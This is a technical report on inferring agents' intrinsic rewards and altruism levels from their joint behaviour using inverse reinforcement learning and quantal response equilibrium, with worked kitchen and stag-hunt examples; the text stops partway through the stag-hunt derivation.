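# Inverse reinforcement learning from several interacting agents with altruistic rewards

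## What does it mean to infer rewards from several agents at once?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program, as long as an observer can describe the consequences of its choices. Researchers first developed these methods for one agent acting alone. In the multi-agent version, several agents interact, and with altruistic rewards, each may also care, positively or negatively, about how the others fare. The observer then has to infer both what each agent wants for itself and how much weight it gives to the others.

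Two cooks, Ana and Ben, share a kitchen. Ana passes Ben a tomato across the counter. Someone who saw only this moment couldn't tell which of several explanations is right. Ana may like passing things, perhaps because it saves walking. She may want the soup delivered and pass Ben the tomato because he is next to the knife. She may not care about the soup but want Ben to do well, and pass him the tomato because he enjoys chopping. Or she may have meant to keep the tomato and passed it by mistake.

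Simulated kitchens like this one are a common test bed for research on cooperation. *Too many cooks* (2020) uses one in which agents chop and plate tomatoes and lettuce. It argues that cooperation is difficult because what each agent should do depends on the future actions and intentions of the others. We introduce the vocabulary for a single agent before addressing that complication.

### One agent and its rewards

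Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *state* $s$ describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where Ana stands, what she holds, and what is in the pot. In each state the agent takes an *action* $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

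Rewards that arrive later count for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a soup worth 1 that goes out two steps from now is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ today. The *value* of a policy in a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

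A companion quantity gives the value of taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding an optimal policy for a given reward function $R$, meaning a policy with the highest possible value in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring $R$ from behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) takes its statement of the problem from Stuart Russell (1998): given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and of what it senses, along with a model of the environment, find the reward function that the agent is optimising. With the reward function, the observer can compute a new policy if someone rearranges the kitchen. Copying the agent's policy directly would be enough to reproduce its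 behaviour, but the copied policy may be useless in the new layout.

### Why the inverse problem has many answers

Suppose Ana gets the same reward $c$ whatever she does. Every policy then has the value $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal. A constant reward, including the all-zero reward, therefore fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

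The ambiguity remains even if we exclude constant rewards. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states, in which an agent keeps returning to a state $s_1$. Its preferred action there leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4, and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. The agent may value $s_1$ itself, but it could just as well value $s_2$ or $s_3$ and return to $s_1$ only to reach them.

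Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer, as a rule of thumb, a reward that fits and separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, objected that this requires a good estimate of the optimal policy, which is hard to get if the agent rarely visits some states. They added that in some environments the best action is no better than the second best, so there is no difference to maximize.

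### Noisy choice and Bayes' rule

Any inference from behaviour to reward needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the behavioural model, and work out how far a real policy can depart from the standard ones before the inferred reward goes wrong. Strict optimality is a poor model of people, since a single slip would rule out the true reward altogether. The usual replacement is the *Boltzmann policy*, under which the agent picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

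$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}.$$

The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ sets how strongly an agent favours actions it values more. Suppose passing the tomato is worth 2 to Ana and keeping it is worth 1. Only the difference of 1 matters, and she passes with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. This is 50 per cent at $\beta = 0$, 73 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and 95 per cent at $\beta = 3$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability approaches 100 per cent and she becomes a perfect maximiser.

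Under this model, a constant reward no longer fits all behavior. It gives every action the same $Q$ and so predicts random choice, which doesn't match a cook who passes nine tomatoes out of ten. Other ambiguities remain, because adding the same constant to every reward still doesn't change behavior. Neither does doubling every reward and halving $\beta$, since $\beta$ and $Q$ enter the model only as a product.

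Since many rewards remain possible, Ramachandran and Amir proposed reporting a probability distribution over them. The observer starts with a prior $P(R)$ and updates it on a *demonstration* $D$, a recorded sequence of states and actions, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{t} \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_R$ is the policy that the behavioural model predicts for reward $R$.

Suppose each of the four explanations for Ana passing the tomato has a prior probability of one quarter, and $\beta = 1$. If Ana likes passing, wants the soup delivered, or wants Ben to do well, let passing be worth 2 and keeping 1, so that she passes with probability 0.731. If the pass was a mistake, the two values are swapped and the probability is 0.269. After one pass, the mistake has a posterior probability of $0.269/(3 \times 0.731 + 0.269)$, or about 11 per cent, and the other three explanations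 have about 30 per cent each. After five passes out of five, the mistake falls to 0.2 per cent and the others are each at almost exactly one third. More passes would not separate these three, because they all predict the same behaviour. Only a situation in which their predictions differ, such as one where Ben has his hands full, could do so.

For the Bayesian approach, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states carry little reward. They prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to choosing the most probable reward under one prior of this type, provided that the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it. On random simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than the older algorithm's. However, their formula treats the denominator of the Boltzmann policy as a constant, although it changes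 with the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the formula's link between rewards and policies ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. They included the denominator explicitly and also put a prior on $\beta$.

### What changes when others are choosing too

A *Markov game* is a setting with states in which several agents act at once. Their joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determines the rewards and the chances of the next state, and each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$ and its own policy $\pi_i$. Because the agents move simultaneously, Ana cannot respond to what Ben is doing at this instant, only to what she expects of him. What counts for her choice is an average over his possible actions:

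$$\bar{Q}_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)\, Q_i(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ stands for everyone except agent $i$.

Suppose passing Ben a tomato is worth 2 to Ana if he takes it and 0 if he leaves it, while chopping it herself is worth 1. If Ben takes nine tomatoes in ten, passing is worth 1.8 on average, so she should pass. If he takes three in ten, passing is worth 0.6, so she should chop. Her best action depends on what Ben does, even though her reward function stays the same. Similar actions can also come from different incentives. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who study social behaviour in animals, point out in *MA-UITD* that an animal approaching a shared resource may want the resource or may be anticipating cooperation or competition from the others there.

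It follows that no policy of Ana's is optimal in itself. It can only be optimal against some policy of Ben's, and his against some policy of hers. Game theory's standard answer is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies $\pi^*$ from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

$$V_i^{\pi^*}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi^*_{-i})}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{, state } s \text{ and alternative policy } \pi_i.$$

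An observer who assumes that the agents are in equilibrium can infer that their rewards are among those that make the observed behavior an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) show in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this may reveal little about the rewards. Their example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which one can catch alone. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hares. An observer who sees both go for the stag learns that neither would have gained by switching to a hare while the other stayed. This restricts four of the game's eight payoffs and leaves the other four free. Some values of those four make the stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so hunting hares is no longer an equilibrium. Others create new equilibria in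 which one hunter goes for the stag and the other for a hare.

It hardly matters which optimal policy a single agent follows, because all of them have the same value. The choice of solution matters more with several agents, since different Nash equilibria of the same game can have different values.

Equilibrium is also a strong assumption about the agents. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, object that many methods assume all team members know each other's preferences from the outset, which is doubtful for people who have just met. They instead give each agent a probability distribution over a few typical reward profiles for its teammate, which the agent updates during the task. They could recover the agents' rewards this way in a simulated two-player search-and-rescue task, but the result depended heavily on the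 choice of profiles, and learning failed to converge when these included goals opposite to the teammate's. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the assumption that agents know each other's preferences but don't require them to be perfectly rational. They start from *quantal response equilibrium*, in which every agent makes a noisy best response to the noisy policies of the others.

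### The early history

Ng and Russell's algorithms (2000) and the Bayesian version (2007) both dealt with one agent. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) modelled how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another, for instance in getting up a hill. The model assumes that agents act approximately rationally given their surroundings and their beliefs about the other agents present, and it infers the most likely goal behind an action. Of the early work, this is the closest in spirit to inferring altruism, although it came from cognitive science and was not called multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning.

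Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010) introduced the problem under that name in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using traffic lights as their example. Each of four intersections was an agent with four possible signal settings and 81 states, one for every combination of low, medium or high traffic waiting on those settings. They learned a reward function for each intersection from about 15,000 of its recorded choices, and a central controller then maximised a weighted sum of the four. The joint state space had some 40 million states, too many to handle at once, so they solved for each intersection separately. Wu and colleagues remark that this amounts to treating teammates as part of the environment. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) also notes that the method has no game-theoretic model and does not allow for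 competing agents.

The weights in that sum look a little like altruism, since they fix how much each agent's reward counts. But they belonged to the controller, and Natarajan and colleagues set them all equal to keep the computation manageable, instead of inferring them from the traffic lights' behaviour.

Researchers began using game theory soon afterwards. The soccer paper reports a Bayesian method for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) built a form of bounded rationality into the equilibrium and extended the approach to large games with unknown dynamics. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021), a review of the field, found that many of the successful solution concepts generalised Nash equilibrium.

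### Two unknowns at once

Most of these methods return one reward function per agent. Ana's might show that passing the tomato is worth 2 to her, but not whether that value comes from wanting the soup made or from wanting to help Ben.

Villin and Dimitrakakis model each agent's reward in two parts. The *intrinsic reward* $r$ is what the agent wants for itself, before any concern for others, and the *altruism level* $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on the others' intrinsic rewards. An agent with an altruism level of zero is selfish, and one with a negative level is hostile. Each agent acts on its *effective reward* $R$, which combines its own intrinsic reward with the weighted rewards of the others, and the observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

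Whether Ana passes tomatoes out of goodwill or because she wants the soup delivered matters when her partner changes. If a cook who hates chopping replaces Ben, a goodwill-driven Ana should stop, but an Ana who wants the soup delivered should carry on for as long as the new cook takes the tomatoes. The observer also has to infer Ana's goodwill and Ben's wants together. Recognising her goodwill requires knowing what Ben wants, and the evidence for that is his behaviour, which may itself reflect how he feels about Ana.

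## How is concern for others written into a reward function?

The simplest way to give Ana some concern for Ben is to add a fraction of his reward to hers. Villin and Dimitrakakis do this for a group of $n$ agents. When the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, agent $i$ acts on the effective reward

$$R_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_i(s,a_i) + \lambda_i \cdot \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

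Dividing the sum of the other agents' rewards by $n-1$ gives their average, which assumes that all the agents' rewards are in common units. At $\lambda = 1$ an agent values the others' average reward as much as its own, and at $\lambda = -1$ it values a loss in their average reward as much as an equal gain in its own. The idea of measuring altruism on a single scale goes back to Jack Sawyer, whose altruism scale (1966) treats it as the weight a person puts on others' welfare relative to their own.

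Suppose a third cook, Chloe, joins the kitchen, and at some moment the intrinsic rewards are 1 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 2 for Chloe. Ana has an altruism level of 0.5, Ben of 0 and Chloe of −1. Then

- Ana's effective reward is $1 + 0.25 \times (4 + 2) = 2.5$,
- Ben's is 4, the same as his intrinsic reward,
- Chloe's is $2 - 0.5 \times (1 + 4) = -0.5$.

Chloe got something she wanted, but the others' success bothers her more.

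If all three had $\lambda = -1$, their effective rewards would be −2, 2.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero. The sum is zero for any intrinsic rewards, because each $r_k$ counts once in full for agent $k$ and $-1/(n-1)$ times for each of the $n-1$ others, so the game is zero-sum. If all three had $\lambda = n-1 = 2$, each would have an effective reward of $1 + 4 + 2 = 7$, and the game would be fully cooperative. An altruism level of 1 makes the game fully cooperative only when there are two agents. With three, an agent at $\lambda = 1$ still weights its own reward twice as heavily as each other agent's.

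### What the linear model leaves out

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with one another, and point out that agents without this knowledge would change their behaviour as they learned. The assumption excludes strangers, and also friends who are wrong about each other's tastes. Suppose Ana passes Ben tomatoes because she thinks he enjoys chopping, but he hates it. An observer who assumes she knows his tastes may conclude that she is hostile.

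They also give each agent a single altruism level that applies to all its partners. This can represent a general tendency such as friendliness, but not a cook who helps Ben and obstructs Chloe. It also cannot represent reciprocity, because Ana's weight on Ben cannot fall when he stops helping her. Each agent could have a separate weight for every other agent, but with ten agents the observer would have to infer 90 weights instead of ten.

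The last assumption is that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action. Ben therefore cannot get a reward at the moment he takes a tomato from Ana, since the handover depends on what both of them do. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that the assumption loses no generality, because the state can record the handover and Ben can get his reward one step later. The larger state space requires more computation, however. For two cooks with five actions each, recording their last joint action multiplies the number of states by up to 25.

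This assumption also limits when altruism can affect behaviour. Ben's present reward does not depend on Ana's present action, so her concern for him can influence her only through the states that follow. If she gave no weight to the future ($\gamma = 0$), her altruism level would not affect her behaviour. Even a single gift of money takes two steps in this model, because Ana hands it over in one step and Ben benefits in the next.

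### Concern that depends on who is ahead

With a constant $\lambda$, Ana is equally generous to Ben whether he is richer or poorer than she is. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed instead that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones with less. For two people with payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, their utility function is

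$$U_i = x_i - p_i \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - q_i \max(x_i - x_j, 0),$$

where $p_i$ is the dislike of being behind, $q_i$ is the dislike of being ahead, $q_i \le p_i$ and $0 \le q_i < 1$. (They write these weights as $\alpha$ and $\beta$.)

This model is linear on either side of equality. Someone who is ahead has $U_i = (1-q_i)x_i + q_i x_j$, which corresponds to $\lambda = q_i/(1-q_i)$. Someone who is behind has $U_i = (1+p_i)x_i - p_i x_j$, which corresponds to $\lambda = -p_i/(1+p_i)$. With $q_i = 0.5$, a person who is ahead has $\lambda = 1$ and is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it away. With $p_i = 4$, a person who is behind has $\lambda = -0.8$ and would pay a dollar to reduce the other's payoff by $1.25. The same person can be generous or hostile depending on who has more. An observer who fits a single $\lambda$ to that person's choices will get a value in between, which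 depends on how often the person was ahead.

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) gave participants a choice on which the two models disagree. Participants could take 400 each for themselves and another person, or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person. In the linear model, the second option is better if $375 + 750\lambda > 400 + 400\lambda$, which holds for any $\lambda$ above about 0.07. An inequity-averse person values it at $375 - 375p_i$, which is always less than the 400 from the first option. In Barcelona, 48 per cent of the 48 participants chose the second option, as did 50 per cent of the 32 in Berkeley.

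A constant weight did not describe Charness and Rabin's participants well either. They fitted several models to 903 decisions, allowing for error, and compared the log-likelihoods, which are closer to zero when the fit is better. The purely self-interested model scored −593.4. Adding a single weight on the other person's payoff raised this to −574.5, and using separate weights for being ahead and behind raised it to −527.7, so most of the improvement came from letting the weight depend on who was ahead. The weight was 0.42 for people who were ahead, equivalent to a $\lambda$ of about 0.73, and close to zero for people who were behind. These weights are averages over people who differ, and Charness and Rabin warn that the estimates depend on which games they chose.

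The other person's conduct also mattered. In some sessions, participants faced the same choice only because the other person had turned down an option that gave each of them 550. The share who gave up 25 to help fell to 7 per cent in Barcelona and 18 per cent in Berkeley. The payoffs were identical, so no rule based on payoffs alone can explain the drop. Charness and Rabin's model accounts for it by adding a term that lowers the weight on the payoff of someone who has misbehaved.

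### Concern as an angle

Psychologists often use the term *social value orientation* for how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* describes a 24-scenario questionnaire that distinguishes four orientations. An individualistic person maximises their own outcome, a cooperative person the joint outcome, a competitive person their lead over the other person, and an altruistic person the other person's outcome.

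Each orientation is a direction on a graph with one's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical. A person with angle $\phi$ maximises $\cos\phi \cdot x_i + \sin\phi \cdot x_j$. Dividing by $\cos\phi$ shows that the altruism level $\lambda$ equals $\tan\phi$. The individualist is at 0° with $\lambda = 0$, the cooperator at 45° with $\lambda = 1$, and the competitor at −45° with $\lambda = -1$. The altruist, here someone who cares only about the other person, is at 90°, where $\lambda$ is infinite.

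McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use the angle in another way. They compute the angle of the rewards that the agents actually received, $\theta = \arctan(\bar{r}_{-i}/r_i)$, where $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others, and penalise the agent for missing its target $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert \theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta \rvert.$$

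An agent with a target of 45° would refuse the unequal split in the choice that Charness and Rabin offered. The equal split hits the target exactly. The unequal one has an angle of $\arctan(750/375)$, or 63.4°, so the agent would lose 25 and miss its target by 18.4°. A linear agent with $\lambda = 1$ would accept the unequal split. McKee and colleagues' agents aim for a ratio, which at 45° makes their behavior closer to inequity aversion than to goodwill.

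### Warm glow

People may also enjoy giving for its own sake. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, called this a "warm glow". In the notation used here, Ana would get a bonus $g$ whenever she passes a tomato, whatever it does for Ben:

$$R_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_i(s,a_i) + g \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_i = \text{pass}].$$

In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, the bonus is part of Ana's intrinsic reward because it depends only on her own action. If she passes only to get the bonus, her altruism level is zero.

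The two motives lead to different behavior when someone else does the giving. If a porter starts bringing Ben all the tomatoes he can use, Ana can stop giving if her motive is concern for Ben. If she enjoys giving, she carries on, because the porter's help doesn't reduce her enjoyment. Andreoni argued similarly that if donors care only about the good a charity does, government contributions funded by taxing them should reduce their gifts by the same amount. If they also value the act of giving, their gifts should fall by less.

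### Preferences chosen by designers

Researchers in reinforcement learning have mostly used these formulas to make simulated agents cooperate. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) adapted Fehr and Schmidt's penalties to games that unfold over time. A single reward is a poor measure of who is ahead in such games, so the paper's agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for less.

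Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combine altruism and fairness in one formula. For two agents with positive returns it is

$$U_i = \big(c\,x_i^{\rho} + (1-c)\,x_j^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

The number $c$ is the weight on oneself, and a lower $\rho$ means a stronger preference for equality. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is linear, with $\lambda = (1-c)/c$. The agent is indifferent to inequality only at this value, not at $\rho = 0$ as the paper says. As $\rho$ approaches $-\infty$, only the smaller return matters. With $c = 0.5$, the split of 375 and 750 is worth 562.5 at $\rho = 1$, and the agent prefers it to 400 each until $\rho$ drops below about −10.7. The agent can therefore dislike inequality and still give up part of an equal split when the other gains enough from it. Under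 Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an agent would never do this, because it would both lose money and end up behind.

Both papers test their agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. McKee and colleagues also use Cleanup. Their populations of 30 agents averaged 1,939 when target angles varied around 75°, 564 when every target was 90°, and −10 when every agent was selfish. In Wei and colleagues' two-agent version, where cleaning fails half the time, both agents did their share of cleaning in nine runs out of ten, compared with two for inequity-averse agents.

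All these agents need to see each other's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes that requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward, then apply the prediction to what it sees happen to the others. Ana then cares about the reward she predicts she would get in Ben's place. In one of the paper's games, at least three of five agents must each give up 1 unit of reward to pull a lever before anyone at the door can collect 10. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever, but some of the self-referencing agents reached the best possible group total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

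This works well when everyone wants the same things. But if Ana loved chopping, she would give Ben tomatoes out of kindness even if he hated chopping. Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder difference in preferences, in which two of five agents valued apples at 2 instead of 1. Self-referencing agents shared the returns more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards, and were about as productive. However, neither type gave more apples to the agents who valued them more, so the test could not show whether self-reference misleads agents that would otherwise take such differences into account.

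McKee and colleagues assigned the angles, while Wei and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues searched for weights that worked well in training. None of these papers infers a preference from behaviour, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis try to recover the weight from it. They need a formula that describes the agents correctly, and a formula's success at producing cooperation is weak evidence that it does so.

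### Another's reward or another's utility

In the linear model, Ana cares about Ben's intrinsic reward. She might instead care about his overall utility, which includes his feelings about her. For two agents, this gives

$$U_1 = r_1 + \alpha_1 U_2, \qquad U_2 = r_2 + \alpha_2 U_1.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $U_1 = r_1 + \alpha_1 r_2 + \alpha_1\alpha_2 U_1$, and therefore

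$$U_1 = \frac{r_1 + \alpha_1 r_2}{1 - \alpha_1\alpha_2},$$

provided that $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ is below 1. The numerator is the linear model with $\lambda_1 = \alpha_1$. The denominator only changes the scale, by the same factor for both agents. If $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.5$, the factor is 4/3, and the agents behave exactly as if they cared about intrinsic rewards and had an inverse temperature one third higher.

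With three agents, the relative weights change too. Let each agent care about the average utility of the other two, with a weight of 0.5 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 0 for Chloe. Then

$$U_A = r_A + 0.25\,U_B + 0.25\,U_C, \qquad U_B = r_B + 0.5\,U_A + 0.5\,U_C, \qquad U_C = r_C.$$

Substituting for $U_B$ and $U_C$ gives $0.875\,U_A = r_A + 0.25\,r_B + 0.375\,r_C$. Ana cares equally about Ben's and Chloe's utilities, but she acts as if Chloe's intrinsic reward mattered 1.5 times as much as Ben's, because pleasing Chloe also pleases Ben. No single altruism level for Ana can reproduce these unequal weights. Even if all three people placed a weight of 0.5 on the others' utilities, they would act as if they placed a weight of $\lambda = 2/3$ on the others' intrinsic rewards.

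Watching the cooks only in pairs would restore the relative weights, but the scale factor would differ between pairs. It is $1/(1 - 0.5 \times 1) = 2$ for Ana and Ben, and 1 for Ana and Chloe. Ana's inverse temperature would seem twice as high with Ben as with Chloe, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis assume, for simplicity, that all agents have the same inverse temperature.

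## How does quantal response equilibrium turn rewards into a likelihood?

To test a guess about what Ana wants and how much she cares about Ben, an observer needs to know how probable her recorded actions would be if the guess were true. For an agent acting alone, the Boltzmann policy gives this probability. When Ben is choosing too, the value of each agent's actions depends on the other's policy, so the observer can't work out one policy before the other. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) deals with this by requiring the two policies to be consistent with each other.

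### Noisy responses to noisy policies

The idea is easiest to see in a game that the agents play once. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed that players choose according to expected payoffs, with some error, and assume that the others do the same. Let $\bar{R}_i(a_i)$ be agent $i$'s expected reward for action $a_i$, averaged over what the others might do under their policies $\pi_{-i}$. In the logit form of QRE,

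$$\pi_i(a_i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\bar{R}_i(a_i))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\,\bar{R}_i(b))} \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

This formula defines $\pi_i$ implicitly, because $\bar{R}_i$ depends on the other agents' policies, which have to satisfy the same equation. A QRE is a fixed point, a set of policies that the formula returns unchanged. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one exists, because the right-hand side changes continuously with the policies, but it does not limit how many there are.

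McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as $\beta$ grows and errors vanish, logit QREs approach Nash equilibria, though not necessarily every Nash equilibrium. At intermediate values of $\beta$, a logit QRE can be far from any Nash equilibrium, because each agent makes mistakes and also responds to the others' mistakes. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) mentions the traveler's dilemma, in which two people each claim compensation for lost luggage. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the person who claimed less also gets a bonus taken from the other's payment. In the Nash equilibrium both make the lowest claim allowed, but for some sizes of bonus the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the highest claim.

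Each agent sees the expected reward of each action plus a random disturbance, and picks the action with the highest total. The exponential formula follows from assuming that the disturbances are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution. Without some restriction on the disturbances, QRE can fit any behaviour, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

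The same formula also describes an agent that makes no errors but gets a bonus for being unpredictable. The entropy of a policy, $\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it chooses at random. Suppose that the agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bar{R}(a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $\bar{R}(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}(\log \pi(a) + 1)$ must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives $\pi(a) \propto \exp(\beta\bar{R}(a))$. For example, if passing the tomato is worth 2 to Ana, keeping it is worth 1 and $\beta = 1$, she passes it 73 per cent of the time. This gives her an average reward of 1.73 and an entropy bonus of 0.58, for a total of 2.31, compared with 2 if she always passed it.

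Adding this bonus is called *entropy regularisation*, and a logit QRE is a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, interpret the bonus as the value of learning about untried actions. Under this interpretation, an agent with a low $\beta$ is exploring rather than making mistakes. The choice probabilities in a single round can't distinguish exploration from mistakes.

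### From one round to many

In a Markov game, actions also affect later states, so expected reward is no longer enough. Villin and Dimitrakakis define a regularised value that counts the agent's entropy bonus at every step:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(R_i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The value of a joint action, $Q_i^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a})$, and its average over the others' policies, $\bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)$, keep their earlier definitions, except that future states now count at their regularised value. The policies form a QRE if

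$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,a_i))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\,\bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,b))} \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and state } s.$$

For fixed policies of the other agents, the policy of agent $i$ that satisfies this equation is its *soft response*. In a QRE, every agent's policy is a soft response to the other agents' policies. With only one agent, there is nothing to average over, so $\bar{Q}$ equals $Q$. $R$ then includes no other agent's reward, and the equation reduces to the Boltzmann policy.

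*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *EvoQRE* (2026), which models traffic, use $\lambda$ for the inverse temperature, while Freihaut and Ramponi use it for the weight on entropy, which is $1/\beta$. In this report, $\lambda$ is always the altruism level.

There is also a substantive difference, because the entropy bonus makes flexibility valuable. Suppose Ana can walk to either of two workstations. At the first, all five of her actions are equally good. At the second, one action is just as good as those five, and the rest are so bad that she never takes them. With $\beta = 1$, the first station offers a bonus of $\log 5 = 1.61$ and the second offers none. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bonus is worth 1.45 when she chooses where to go, so she goes to the first station 81 per cent of the time. Without a bonus on future steps, she would go to each equally often. An observer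 who left out the bonus would wrongly conclude that Ana finds the first station more rewarding.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) include the future bonus in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* and point out that some earlier definitions of QRE for Markov games differ from theirs on this. In their *soft-Bellman equilibrium*, every agent follows this kind of forward-looking, single-agent Boltzmann policy, given how the others behave.

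### The likelihood of a demonstration

For a given set of intrinsic rewards $r$, altruism levels $\lambda$ and inverse temperature $\beta$, let $\pi^*$ be the QRE. The agents choose simultaneously and independently once they know the state, so the probability of their actions in a demonstration is a product over steps and agents:

$$P(D\mid r,\lambda,\beta) = \prod_t\prod_i \pi_i^*(a_{i,t}\mid s_t).$$

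The product also includes the state transition probabilities, but these are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. If several groups supply demonstrations, the observer computes a QRE for each group and multiplies the likelihoods.

Ana's altruism level affects this likelihood by changing the weight she gives to Ben's reward and by changing her policy, to which Ben responds. Ben's actions are therefore evidence about her altruism as well as his own.

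The observer seldom knows $\beta$. Villin and Dimitrakakis put a prior on it and average the action probabilities over that prior, separately at each step:

$$P(D\mid r,\lambda) = \prod_t \int \pi^*(\mathbf{a}_t\mid s_t;\beta)\,dP(\beta).$$

Taken literally, this describes agents who draw a new inverse temperature at every step. If $\beta$ is a lasting trait, the integral belongs outside the product. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so that Ana passes each tomato with probability 0.73 or 0.95, and she passes all ten. Averaging over $\beta$ at every step gives a likelihood of $0.842^{10} = 0.18$, while averaging once over the whole record gives $(0.731^{10} + 0.953^{10})/2 = 0.33$. Only the second method lets the observer use Ana's earlier choices to predict how consistent her later ones will be.

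### A stag hunt with altruistic hunters

All of this assumes that the rewards determine the QRE. A stag hunt shows whether they do. Let two hunters each get 4 if both go for the stag. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes for the stag alone gets 0. Both have altruism level $\lambda$. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability $p$, the effective rewards are

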